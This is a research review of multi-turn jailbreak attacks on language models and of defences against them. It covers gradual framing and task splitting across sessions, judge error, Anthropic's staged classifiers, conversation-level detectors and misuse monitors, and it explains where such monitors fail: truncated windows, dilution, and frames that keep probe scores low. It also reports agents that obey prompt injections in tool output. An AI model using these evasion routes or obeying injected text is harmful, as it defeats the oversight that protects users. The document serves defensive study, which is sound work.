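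Another experiment by Li and colleagues roughly shows how much feedback helps. They ran three versions of X-Teaming with the same seven-turn limit and number of retries. The simplest followed one fixed plan. The middle version used numerical scores to choose from a pool of plans. In the most flexible version, an attacker model reasoned about the whole conversation so far.

| Version of the attack | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash |
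|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan | 77% | 54% | 47% | 27% |
| Choice of plans by score | 81% | 64% | 60% | 34% |
| Choice by an attacker model | 98% | 82% | 70% | 47% |

The most flexible version beat the fixed plan by 20 to 28 points. It also had more plans to choose from, so feedback doesn't explain the whole gain. The fixed plan's results are perhaps more informative. It succeeded on 54 per cent of requests to GPT-4o and 47 per cent to Llama-3.3-70B, while direct requests from the same test set, with the same judge, succeeded on 12 and 5 per cent. The attacker could still retry with the fixed plan, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a planned conversation seems to work even when the attacker barely adapts it.

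Li and colleagues also tested how parts of ActorAttack contribute to its success. The method approaches a forbidden subject by several routes and uses a chain of intermediate reasoning along each one. Removing the chains reduced success substantially on all three models they tested. Increasing the number of routes from one to five raised success, but by less with each added route. Because the attack counted as successful if any route worked, at least some of this gain came from having more attempts, though Li and colleagues attribute it to covering the subject from different angles.

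*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes feedback altogether by using fixed scripts, so every model receives the same messages. The benchmark contains 10,389 attacks of two to six messages, covering 2,665 harmful goals. The team trained language models to write the scripts, tested the scripts on a panel of other models, and kept those that worked. High success rates on MultiBreak are therefore partly due to this selection.

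Song and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the extra turns. They generated single-message attacks for the same goals and found that the advantage of the multi-turn scripts grew with the number of turns. In one category, six-turn scripts had a success rate 44.8 points higher than single messages. However, a different AI system wrote the single messages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the extra turns from the skill of the writer. The category with the 44.8-point gap was also one of five chosen because single messages had done worst in them. Some of those low scores will have been due to chance, so choosing these categories makes the improvement look larger than it is.

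### Judge error

Replies that discuss the forbidden subject but contain nothing harmful are harder to score than refusals, and gradual attacks probably produce more of them than direct requests do. A lenient judge that counts these replies as successes can therefore make build-up look effective when it isn't.

Suppose an attack truly succeeds 10 per cent of the time, whether direct or gradual. After a direct request, the other replies are all refusals, which the judge scores correctly. After a gradual build-up, the other replies are harmless discussions of the subject, and the judge wrongly counts 30 per cent of them as successes. The measured success rates would be 10 per cent for the direct request and 37 per cent for the gradual one, even though the build-up made no difference. Using the same judge for both conditions wouldn't remove this error.

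*MT-JailBench* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It compares each attack's success rate according to the attack's own judge with the rate when three judges had to agree. On GPT-4o, Crescendo's rate fell from 74.2 to 64.8 per cent, and Foot-in-the-Door's from 86.8 to 17.6 per cent.

This weakens the comparison between direct, repeated and gradual requests, because Li and colleagues used Foot-in-the-Door as their gradual attack. They used a different judge from the one that produced the 86.8 per cent, so their 71 per cent for GPT-4o could still be about right. Requiring three judges to agree can also miss real successes. If each judge independently misses 10 per cent of them, the three together reject about 27 per cent. But human readers need to check the results before anyone relies on the size of the gap between 18 per cent for repetition and 71 per cent for build-up.

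With the smaller allowance and all three judges, Crescendo still succeeded on 67.3 per cent of tasks on GPT-4o and 18.3 per cent on GPT-5, compared with 17.6 and 7.6 per cent for Foot-in-the-Door. Gradual attacks vary in strength, so a result for one may not apply to the others.

Kumarappan and Mujoo checked their judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, against human readers. Its verdicts matched theirs on 98.0 per cent of replies, but about one in nine of the replies it marked as successes was a false positive. Errors of that size can't account for the 32-point difference on GPT-4o, but they could account for much of the difference between 0.1 and 1.7 per cent on Claude 3 Haiku.

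A judge that works well on one model's replies can fail on another's. In a sample of MultiBreak conversations, Song and colleagues found that a GPT judge agreed with people on 91.3 per cent of replies from GPT-4.1-mini but on only 13.4 per cent of those from a small DeepSeek model. All of its errors on the DeepSeek replies were harmful replies that it missed. Llama Guard agreed with people on 77.2 per cent of the DeepSeek replies but wrongly flagged 60 per cent of the harmless ones.

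Judges can disagree about success rates by more than framing could plausibly change them. Song and colleagues also ran RedQueen, an older set of multi-turn attacks, on GPT-4.1-mini. The measured success rate was 6.2 per cent with Llama Guard as the judge and 58.2 per cent with the GPT judge.

### One success in many tries

The same script can fail once and succeed the next time, so Song and colleagues report the share of scripts that succeed within one, five and ten tries. With the GPT judge, these shares were 26.6, 66.5 and 77.9 per cent for the small DeepSeek model, and 80.4, 91.2 and 93.2 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini.

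A success rate over several tries depends on how evenly the chance of success is spread. If script i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each independent try, then over N tries:

share that succeeds at least once = average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

share that succeeds every time = average of pᵢᴺ

Had every script had the same 26.6 per cent chance on DeepSeek, about 95 per cent of them would have succeeded within ten tries. The actual 77.9 per cent means that some scripts were much more likely to work than others. Two invented models show how far apart the measures can be:

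| Model | One try | At least once in ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every script has a 30% chance | 30% | 97% | Less than 0.001% |
| Three scripts in ten always work, the rest never do | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The right measure depends on the harm. A student needs the canal essay only once, and dangerous instructions do harm the first time a model provides them, so "at least once" is the right measure for both. OpenAI also uses it in its multi-turn tests. Reliability matters more to someone who wants to run the same conversation thousands of times, for instance to produce fraudulent messages.

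Judging what build-up does requires knowing how often the same request succeeds when repeated, with and without the frame. A frame might make a model always comply with a request it would otherwise always refuse, or it might only raise the chance of compliance from 5 to 15 per cent, so that the attack still depends on repeated attempts. Li and colleagues counted a request as broken if any reply in the conversation passed the threshold, so their experiments can't distinguish these cases. Kumarappan and Mujoo sent each last message once with its history and once without, which gives a fair average over many scripts but doesn't show how reliably any one script works.

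### Human attackers in 2024

Evidence of a gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks predates most of the automated methods. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues paid experienced red-teamers to attack four defences built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For each of 240 harmful tasks, up to three people had 30 minutes each to find a jailbreak through an ordinary chat interface. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier then checked their successes.

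The red-teamers succeeded on 70.4 to 87.9 per cent of the tasks against three of the defences, and on 51.7 per cent against the fourth, the circuit breakers that Microsoft later used in its study of activations. The team also ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three defences it could test this way, and counted a task as broken if any of the six worked. The automated attacks broke 8.3 per cent of the tasks on the defence where people broke 51.7 per cent, 10.0 per cent where people broke 75.4 per cent, and 68.3 per cent where people broke 87.9 per cent.

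The result showed that a defence could look nearly perfect in single-turn tests and still fail against a patient person. But it didn't measure the effect of build-up, because the single-turn and multi-turn attacks differed in more than the number of turns. People rather than programs ran the multi-turn attacks, and they could think about each reply and spend up to half an hour on each attempt. Li, Han and colleagues advise caution in comparing the figures.

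The published dataset contains 537 successful attack conversations, with 2,912 prompts in total. Later researchers have used it to test models and safeguards. Because it leaves out failed attacks, researchers can't calculate the original success rate from it, or use it alone to find out how successful conversations differ from failed ones.

### Newer models

Many of the controlled experiments used models that are now old or small. The seven models in Li and colleagues' ordering test include two versions of Vicuna, which dates from 2023. Much of the best evidence comes from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, for illegal activities, history added less than half as much on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o, so the size of the effect in older models may be a poor guide to its size in current ones.

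Results from small models can also mislead in the other direction. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, Cisco researchers ran multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Success rates ranged from 25.86 per cent to about 93 per cent. The lowest rate was for a version of Google's Gemma 3 with only 1 billion parameters, by far the smallest of the eight. It may have resisted the attacks or simply been unable to write answers good enough to count as successful attacks.

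Cisco later tested 15 closed models, which companies offer only as a service. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) report results from 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table shows some of the models with the largest differences between single-turn and multi-turn results, and two of those that did best on single-turn prompts.

| Target model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
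|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Ranking these models by their single-turn results alone would be misleading. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same results on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. Nova 2 Lite did poorly on single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models.

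The single-turn prompts came from a separate collection, not from the final messages of the multi-turn attacks, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of build-up. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative, not causal. The collection included many deliberately difficult prompts, some disguised or reworded. All three Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks than against these prompts, by 26 to 35 points. It is more likely that the single prompts happened to suit those models' weaknesses than that conversation made the models safer.

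In Cisco's tests, Crescendo-style escalation had the lowest success rate of the five multi-turn strategies, averaging 20.04 per cent over the 15 models, and role-play had the highest, at 29.89 per cent. Escalation's low rank isn't evidence against framing in general, because role-play can also build a frame by assigning the model a part and a set of norms. The differences between models were far larger than those between strategies, with at least 79 percentage points separating the most and least resistant models for every strategy.

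A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In Cisco's comparison, the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 points lower with reasoning turned on, while the single-turn rate was only 10 points lower. Perhaps reasoning lets a model consider where a conversation is heading, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

These results describe the models themselves, without the filters and instructions that companies add to their products. Cisco's researchers have also attacked the products. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that they obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually. This shows that the attack is possible on widely used chatbots. To show what the five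 turns added, the researchers would also need to compare them with direct requests and count the failures.

The 88 per cent success rate in the article's headline matches the highest figure in Conley and Chang's report from May, which was for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. Readers could easily take it as the rate for those three chatbots, but the highest multi-turn rates in that report were 16.20 per cent for Claude models and 24.68 per cent for OpenAI models.

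Companies have since released newer models. OpenAI reports an improvement for GPT-6 Astra over its earlier models, but that comparison doesn't show how much a build-up adds. To measure this on a current model, researchers could send the same final request alone, after the build-up, and after an irrelevant history of equal length. They would need to allow the same number of tries in each case and have people check the replies.

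## Safeguards that read the whole conversation

A safeguard that reads the whole conversation can catch jailbreaks that a message-level filter misses, but it costs more to run and is also exposed to the frame the jailbreak builds. Whether the extra context is worth having depends on how the safeguard combines the messages and which conversations its developers used to set the alarm threshold.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

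In January 2026 Anthropic described a redesign of the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The older design used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain that attackers could get past both by scattering a request through harmless-looking material or having the model disguise its answer, so that neither the input nor the output looked harmful on its own.

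The redesign replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates it, with the preceding conversation included in each check. A flag at any point blocks the rest of the reply. At the bookshop, such a classifier could recognise "Blue was in the greenhouse that night" as a spoiler, because its input would include the customer's request, ten turns earlier, to call the murderer Blue.

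To test each design, Anthropic had red-teamers look for universal jailbreaks, meaning strategies that work on most questions in a field. The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five of them answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Model it guarded | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computation (older design = 100) | Real queries refused |
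|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as the older pair, but the counts are very small. Testers found two in 226,000 queries, and at the older design's rate they would have found about four. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. The designs also guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

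Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the two older systems. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the newer systems' favour between 4 and 5 per cent of the time. The comparison is still rough because the questions and the red-teamers' rewards changed between rounds.

The exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computation than the older pair, because a larger model now had to check the output. Anthropic reduced the cost by adding a first stage. A classifier about a third of the size screens every exchange and passes roughly 10 per cent of them to the full classifier. The first stage can afford to be oversensitive, because a false alarm there leads to a second check and not to a refusal. If the full classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

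small classifier, then full classifier: 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

About 77 per cent of that cost comes from the first stage. Anthropic therefore replaced the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run because the guarded model has already computed the activations. The probe passes on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges:

probe, then full classifier: 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about an eighth of the computation used before, in line with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. With more efficient classifiers as well, the final system uses about one-fortieth of the computation of the first exchange classifier, or about one twenty-ninth of that of the older pair. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1 per cent added computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

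Gradual framing complicates the training of such a probe. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token as it appears. Suppose two conversations share an innocent opening and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent probability of harm throughout the opening, because half the examples that start this way have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token a weight:

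wₜ ∝ exp(zₜ / τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't raise an alarm, and τ, set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe is therefore penalized very little for treating the shared opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation.

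When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55 per cent and the classifier's at 45 per cent. In tests on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the combination worked better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

The final system refused 0.05 per cent of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. Some of those queries may have been genuine attacks, so the share of harmless queries it refused could be lower. Anthropic describes this as an 87 per cent drop, measured from the 0.38 per cent reported for the first version of its classifiers in 2025, but the drop is only about a third from the 0.073 per cent refused by the older pair in the table. The exchange classifier alone refused fewer queries than the final system.

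The red-team results pool every kind of jailbreak, so they can't show how well the system handles gradual framing. In Microsoft's Crescendo experiment, restoring the earlier turns lowered the probes' readings. Anthropic trained its probe on different data and backs it up with a classifier, but the classifier checks only the exchanges the probe passes on, so it would miss any frame that kept the probe's score low throughout.

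### A detector built for conversations

Anthropic's exchange classifier is a language model that processes the conversation as one continuous text. This takes a lot of compute in long chats because attention compares every token with every other. Doubling the text quadruples the compute needed for attention.

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler published a design in June 2026 that needs less computation. A small language model encodes each message separately into a summary and a representation of each token. A second module compares the summaries and can use the token representations for more detail. Processing 24 messages of 256 tokens as one continuous text would require about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. Encoding them separately requires 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the second module adds fewer than 0.2 million.

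The detector does not read the assistant's latest reply, so it can return a result before the user sees that reply. Hu and colleagues compared it with general-purpose models that they had prompted to spot jailbreaks, using 14,038 conversations.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Flags that were correct | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 0.94 | 2.8% |
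| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 0.87 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four messages only | 36.2% | 88.5% | 0.51 | 3.4% |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score, which is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × caught × correct / (caught + correct)

The comparison gives the Zscaler detector an advantage, because it was trained on 98,626 conversations that covered much the same attack strategies as the test, and the other models were not. The team removed test conversations that duplicated training material, but similar ones could remain. Jailbreaks made up 41.7 per cent of the test, far more than in real traffic, where a much larger share of flags would be false alarms.

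The detector is efficient because it strictly limits how much text it reads, but this creates a weakness. It keeps only the latest 24 messages, so it misses the opening of a longer conversation. It also cuts each message to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. If the tutoring student uploaded the course packet as one message, the detector would read only part of the syllabus. It would not read the marking guide, the sample essays or the blank page that asks for the canal essay.

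### Scanning with gradients

A detector doesn't have to be a separately trained classifier. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tests an existing method, GradSafe, which uses the guarded model itself. GradSafe attaches the word "Sure" to a request and computes the gradient, a list of numbers describing how the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. In a safety-trained model, harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients on certain parameters. The detector compares a new request with the average for known harmful ones:

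score = cos(gradient for this request, average gradient for harmful requests)

GradSafe was designed for single prompts. To apply it to a conversation, the researchers slid a window over the user's messages, scored the messages inside it as one text at each position, and kept the highest score. The window could hold anywhere from one user message to all of them, but it never included the assistant's replies.

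The researchers ran the scanner on the 537 attack conversations that human red-teamers wrote in 2024 and on 149 conversations in which an automated version of Crescendo succeeded. They compared these with 2,000 innocent conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. ROC-AUC is how often a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent conversation, and random guessing would give 0.5.

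| User messages in each window | ROC-AUC, human-written attacks | ROC-AUC, successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 |

For the human-written attacks, the scanner did best overall when it read one message at a time. In conversations with seven or more user messages, windows of one and two were practically level at 0.86, while reading everything together scored 0.74. The researchers attribute the decline to dilution, since every unrelated message in the window pulls the gradient away from the harmful direction. Simplified arithmetic gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the harmful message lines up perfectly with the harmful direction, and each of k harmless messages adds an equally long gradient at right angles to everything else:

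score = 1 / √(1 + k)

The score falls from 1 to 0.58 with two harmless messages and to 0.38 with six. Real gradients don't add up this neatly, but harmless messages still lower the score.

The scanner did worse than chance on Crescendo. A value of about 0.3 means that the scanner usually rated a successful attack as safer than an ordinary chat. Crescendo's user messages are neutral and polished, while real conversations contain plenty of emotional, suggestive or adversarial-looking language. The harmful content appears mainly in the replies, which the scanner doesn't read.

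### Why context helps some detectors and hurts others

Anthropic's classifier improved when it was given each output together with its input, while the gradient scanner got worse as its windows grew. These findings are compatible because the two detectors use the added text differently. The scanner merges all the messages in a window into one text and reduces that text to one score, so irrelevant material weakens the signal. A detector that compares messages can learn which ones are relevant to one another.

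Hu and colleagues tested this difference directly. They kept the part of their detector that encodes each message, but removed the module that compares messages and averaged the encodings instead. Both versions received the same text. With averaging, the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 92.1 to 75.6 per cent and the false positive rate rose from 2.8 to 4.6 per cent. Nothing else about the design had changed, so most of the loss must come from how the detector combined the messages.

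Detection also depended on the kind of attack. A window of one message could catch the human-written attacks because they often contained at least one message that looked suspicious by itself. No window size worked for successful Crescendo attacks, probably because the scanner needed the assistant's replies rather than more of the user's messages.

Dilution doesn't always happen, even with gradients. On a second model, Qwen2.5, every window size scored between 0.55 and 0.59, and reading all the messages together scored highest. The method barely worked on that model, so the better result for full context is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that shorter windows work better on every model.

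A monitor's instructions can matter as much as the amount of text it receives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some harmful transcripts, the user had split a forbidden task into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool such as an email reader returned text containing a prompt injection, and the agent obeyed it. The table gives the results for three monitors, all using Google's Gemma 4 model.

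| What the monitor reads | What it has to judge | ROC-AUC, split tasks | ROC-AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| The whole transcript so far | The intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The whole transcript so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |

On split tasks, the history helped the monitor whichever question it had to answer. On prompt injection, the monitor that judged intent did little better than guessing, although it read the same transcript as the best monitor. The innocent transcripts in that test also contained the malicious instruction, but the agent had ignored it. A monitor could therefore tell the two groups apart by looking at what the agent did, but not by looking for bad intent, which was present in both.

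Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first alarm. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. With false positives limited to 10 per cent, the monitor that judged intent flagged 95.6 per cent of the split tasks but was timely on only 16.6 per cent. The monitor that judged actions flagged 94.3 per cent and was timely on 43.3 per cent. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

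This measure may be too strict for gradual framing. A defender would often want an alarm one message before the model complies, and many of the intent monitor's "early" alarms came on the user message just before the harmful step. But much earlier alarms interrupt people who might never have asked for anything forbidden. The monitors also reacted to requests the agent declined. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of transcripts in which it refused at the first harmful step.

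### Setting the threshold on real conversations

The gradient scanner performed much worse when the innocent conversations in its test were real than when an AI had written them. The first test used 183 AI-written innocent conversations. With a window of three messages, the scanner's ROC-AUC was 0.98, and the best threshold flagged 8.7 per cent of the innocent conversations. With real conversations from WildChat and the same window, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.76, and that threshold flagged 90.9 per cent of the innocent conversations.

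The AI-written chats were polite discussions of subjects such as cooking and travel, whereas real users wander between topics, write role-play, get upset and ask about sensitive subjects. The AI-written chats were also shorter, which accounts for an unknown part of this drop. A few of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates, so not every flag was a mistake, but a threshold that stops nine conversations in ten is unusable.

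*Conf-Guard* reports the same pattern with a different kind of detector. GPT-4.1, judging each reply, halted none of the innocent conversations in four AI-generated datasets, but about 13 per cent of those in two datasets that used real WildChat conversations. A safeguard's false positive rate on AI-generated conversations can therefore be a very poor guide to how often it will interrupt customers. Thresholds also have to suit the model. In the gradient study, the threshold set for Llama flagged between 39 and 83 per cent of innocent conversations when applied to Qwen2.5, depending on the window.

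Conf-Guard itself sets its threshold from past attacks instead of innocent conversations. To guarantee stopping a share γ of new attacks in time, the threshold must stop at least this many of n past ones:

required number = (n + 1) × γ, rounded up

With 60 past attacks and a target of 95 per cent, the threshold has to stop 58 of them before the jailbreak. Conf-Guard uses the least restrictive threshold that does so. With 15 past attacks, the formula requires stopping 16, which is impossible, so the method halts every conversation at the start. A developer needs at least 19 past attacks before a 95 per cent target is useful.

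The guarantee holds for any score, however poor, because it relies on ranking. If a new attack comes from the same source as the past ones, it is equally likely to take any place when all of them are ranked from easiest to hardest to stop. This requires the conversations to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them wouldn't change how probable the collection is. They would be exchangeable if, for example, the developer picked red-teamers at random from a fixed pool and every later attacker came from that pool too. Turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so the guarantee still holds if an attacker adapts from one message to the next.

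Attackers who learn that one style gets blocked will try another, and new techniques appear after the developer has set the threshold. The guarantee's occasional failures on unfamiliar attack strategies therefore matter in practice.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past attacks a developer might have collected. A developer who uses 19 attacks and aims to stop 95 per cent of new ones has about a 14 per cent chance of getting a threshold that stops fewer than 90 per cent. Larger collections make this less likely.

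The number of innocent conversations the safeguard halts depends on the score it uses, so the team added a second score to the guard model's own. It measures how far each reply is from the five most similar replies in a set of innocent conversations. The team then picked the best combination of the two scores for each dataset and allowed it to halt 5 per cent of innocent conversations. Harmful replies got through in 3.4 to 12.5 per cent of the AI-generated attack conversations. For attacks built on prompts from human red-teamers, the figures were 19.8 per cent with an ordinary target model and 47.2 per cent with one set up to comply more readily.

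### Tasks split across sessions

Reading the whole conversation doesn't help when the bookshop customer asks about one scene in each of ten chats. In the October 2026 benchmark, Pramod and colleagues split every task within a single transcript, so their results don't measure this problem, but their formal description extends to it. If each piece of a task goes to a separate agent, a monitor that reads one agent's transcript reads only one piece of the task, just as a message-level filter does within one conversation.

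Splitting a task can also make the model itself more likely to help. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful tasks, already divided into pieces, and varied only how the pieces arrived. The average success rate was 18.7 per cent when one prompt contained all the pieces, 26 per cent when they came as successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4 per cent when each piece went to a new session. The pattern didn't hold for every model. Unlike gradual framing, which adds context that gives a model reasons to comply, splitting a task across sessions removes context that might have led it to refuse.

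The simplest response is to join all of a user's sessions into one long text and give it to a language model. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* on two sets of 54 scenarios. In the harder set, the attacks had softer wording, and some could not be detected from any single session. A judge that read one session at a time caught about half as many attacks on the harder set as on the easier one, and so did a judge that read the full log. The log fitted comfortably into the model's context, so truncation can't explain the drop. A third version, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments from all the sessions, performed well on both sets. The test was small and used one family of models, but its results agree with the gradient study's finding that giving a model more text is no substitute for selecting the relevant parts.

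Selection has a weakness of its own. A fragment may look harmless until a later session supplies its counterpart, and by then the safeguard may have discarded it. Isak and Dressman avoid this with a checklist. Experts list the components that a particular kind of harm requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's replies and marks which components they supplied, and the system merges the marks for each user:

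V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₘ

Each v is a row of ones and zeros for one session, and V has a one in every position where at least one session has a one. At the bookshop, the checklist for a detective novel might be the murderer, the motive and the method. Three chats with the rows 100, 010 and 001 combine to 111, which means the customer has learned the whole ending. Asking the same thing twice doesn't add to the checklist, though it would raise a running total such as CUSUM.

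Isak and Dressman compared three designs on 336 scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately was right in 96.2 per cent of its alarms but caught only 44.6 per cent of the attacks. Keeping the 20 most suspicious messages across sessions raised the detection rate to 72.0 per cent, and the checklist raised it to 75.0 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement came from linking the sessions. The checklist can detect only harms for which an expert has already written a list.

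Because marks never expire, innocent users collect them too. Suppose each ordinary session has a 1 per cent chance of supplying each of three components. After 100 sessions, about a quarter of innocent users would have supplied all three. Isak and Dressman mixed benign sessions into attackers' histories and found that detection held up, but that doesn't show what happens to innocent users with long histories. Deleting old marks would reduce the problem, but a patient attacker could then wait for earlier marks to be deleted.

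All of this assumes that the attacker uses one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting cyberattacks spread over many accounts. The system gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads several of its transcripts together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This noticeably delays only about 1 per cent of requests.

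In simulated traffic with 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8 per cent of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47 per cent of innocent conversations. A monitor that read each transcript separately caught 55 per cent at the same false positive rate. The advantage shrinks as innocent traffic grows, and real services have far more of it than the simulation did.

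The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of an attack in new sessions and under new accounts. In a two-month red-team exercise, Brown and colleagues found that the system flagged harmful requests more often as related material accumulated across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. When someone keeps retrying a jailbreak, their earlier attempts may therefore reveal more than a longer record of the current one.

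### The cost to privacy

Linking sessions means keeping records of what people said and connecting them to a person. A user ID is the least intrusive link, but anyone can get around it by opening a second account. Isak and Dressman suggest studying identifiers that are harder to multiply, such as payment details, device fingerprints and internet addresses. These reveal more about the user, and some can link different people by mistake. Students in a university library may share one internet address, so ten of them asking the tutoring assistant about different parts of the canal essay could look like one student assembling it.

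Grouping requests by content doesn't require personal identifiers. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a defence that checks each request against the history of everyone's requests, designed for services with no reliable session or address data. But grouping by content puts many more people under observation. In Brown and colleagues' system, a model may read an innocent user's transcript because it resembles a stranger's, and the user has no way of knowing.

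Removing names from the records offers limited protection. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent with web access received 30 ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details masked. It identified one person by combining clues that weren't identifying individually. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group. The researchers had chosen all 30 because they seemed relevant to privacy, so one in thirty isn't an estimate for ordinary chats. Still, the risk grows with every conversation a company links, because linking brings scattered clues together, which is also why it helps to detect a divided task. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how requests develop over a conversation, concludes that those who hold such logs must restrict access and store less, rather than rely on superficial redaction alone.

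A company could store less by deleting the text of each session and keeping only the checklist's row of ones and zeros, which would greatly limit what a leak could expose. But a mark next to "weapon component" is sensitive in itself, and without the text neither the company nor the user could check whether the mark was a mistake.

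## Making the model's own judgement steadier

A company can also make the model itself harder to sway, and so rely less on outside classifiers and records of what users have said. The most direct way is more safety training, but the usual kind teaches a model to refuse single requests, and much of the effect disappears over a multi-turn conversation. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports that a model handling both images and text, trained on single turns, scored 73.20 for safety on single-turn tests and 26.94 on multi-turn ones.

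### Why single-turn training transfers poorly

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, set out conditions under which single-turn training would protect a conversation. Let Q be the probability that the model gives to unsafe next words. If a conversation carries the same harmful intent as a bare request in the training data, then:

Q in the conversation after training ≤ e^(2ε − Δ) × Q in the conversation before training

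Δ measures how far training lowered Q for the bare request, and ε limits how much Q can differ between the bare request and the conversation. Suppose training cuts Q about twentyfold for the bare request (Δ = 3). If ε is 0.5, Q in the conversation falls to at most 14 per cent of its earlier value. If ε is 1.5, the inequality guarantees no reduction. Gradual framing presumably makes ε large, since it is meant to make the conversation look unlike the bare request. For example, a tutor that has learned to refuse "write my essay" may not refuse "the fourth one, in the same format".

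Better single-turn training still helps. TRACE gives extra weight to the early words of a safe reply that lead to a refusal, and suppresses likely unsafe alternatives as well as the exact words of a bad reply. Across five models and seven multi-turn attacks, the average attack success rate was 28.98 per cent with TRACE, compared with 52.81 per cent for earlier methods. Scores on two general ability tests fell by at most 1.23 points, although those tests do not measure needless refusals.

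### Training on conversations

Other developers train models directly on conversations. According to *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), they have used attack dialogues with safe replies, pairs of better and worse replies, and contests in which an attacker model and a defender model improve together. Developers who train on attack dialogues usually have to mix in helpful ones carefully, or the model learns to refuse too much.

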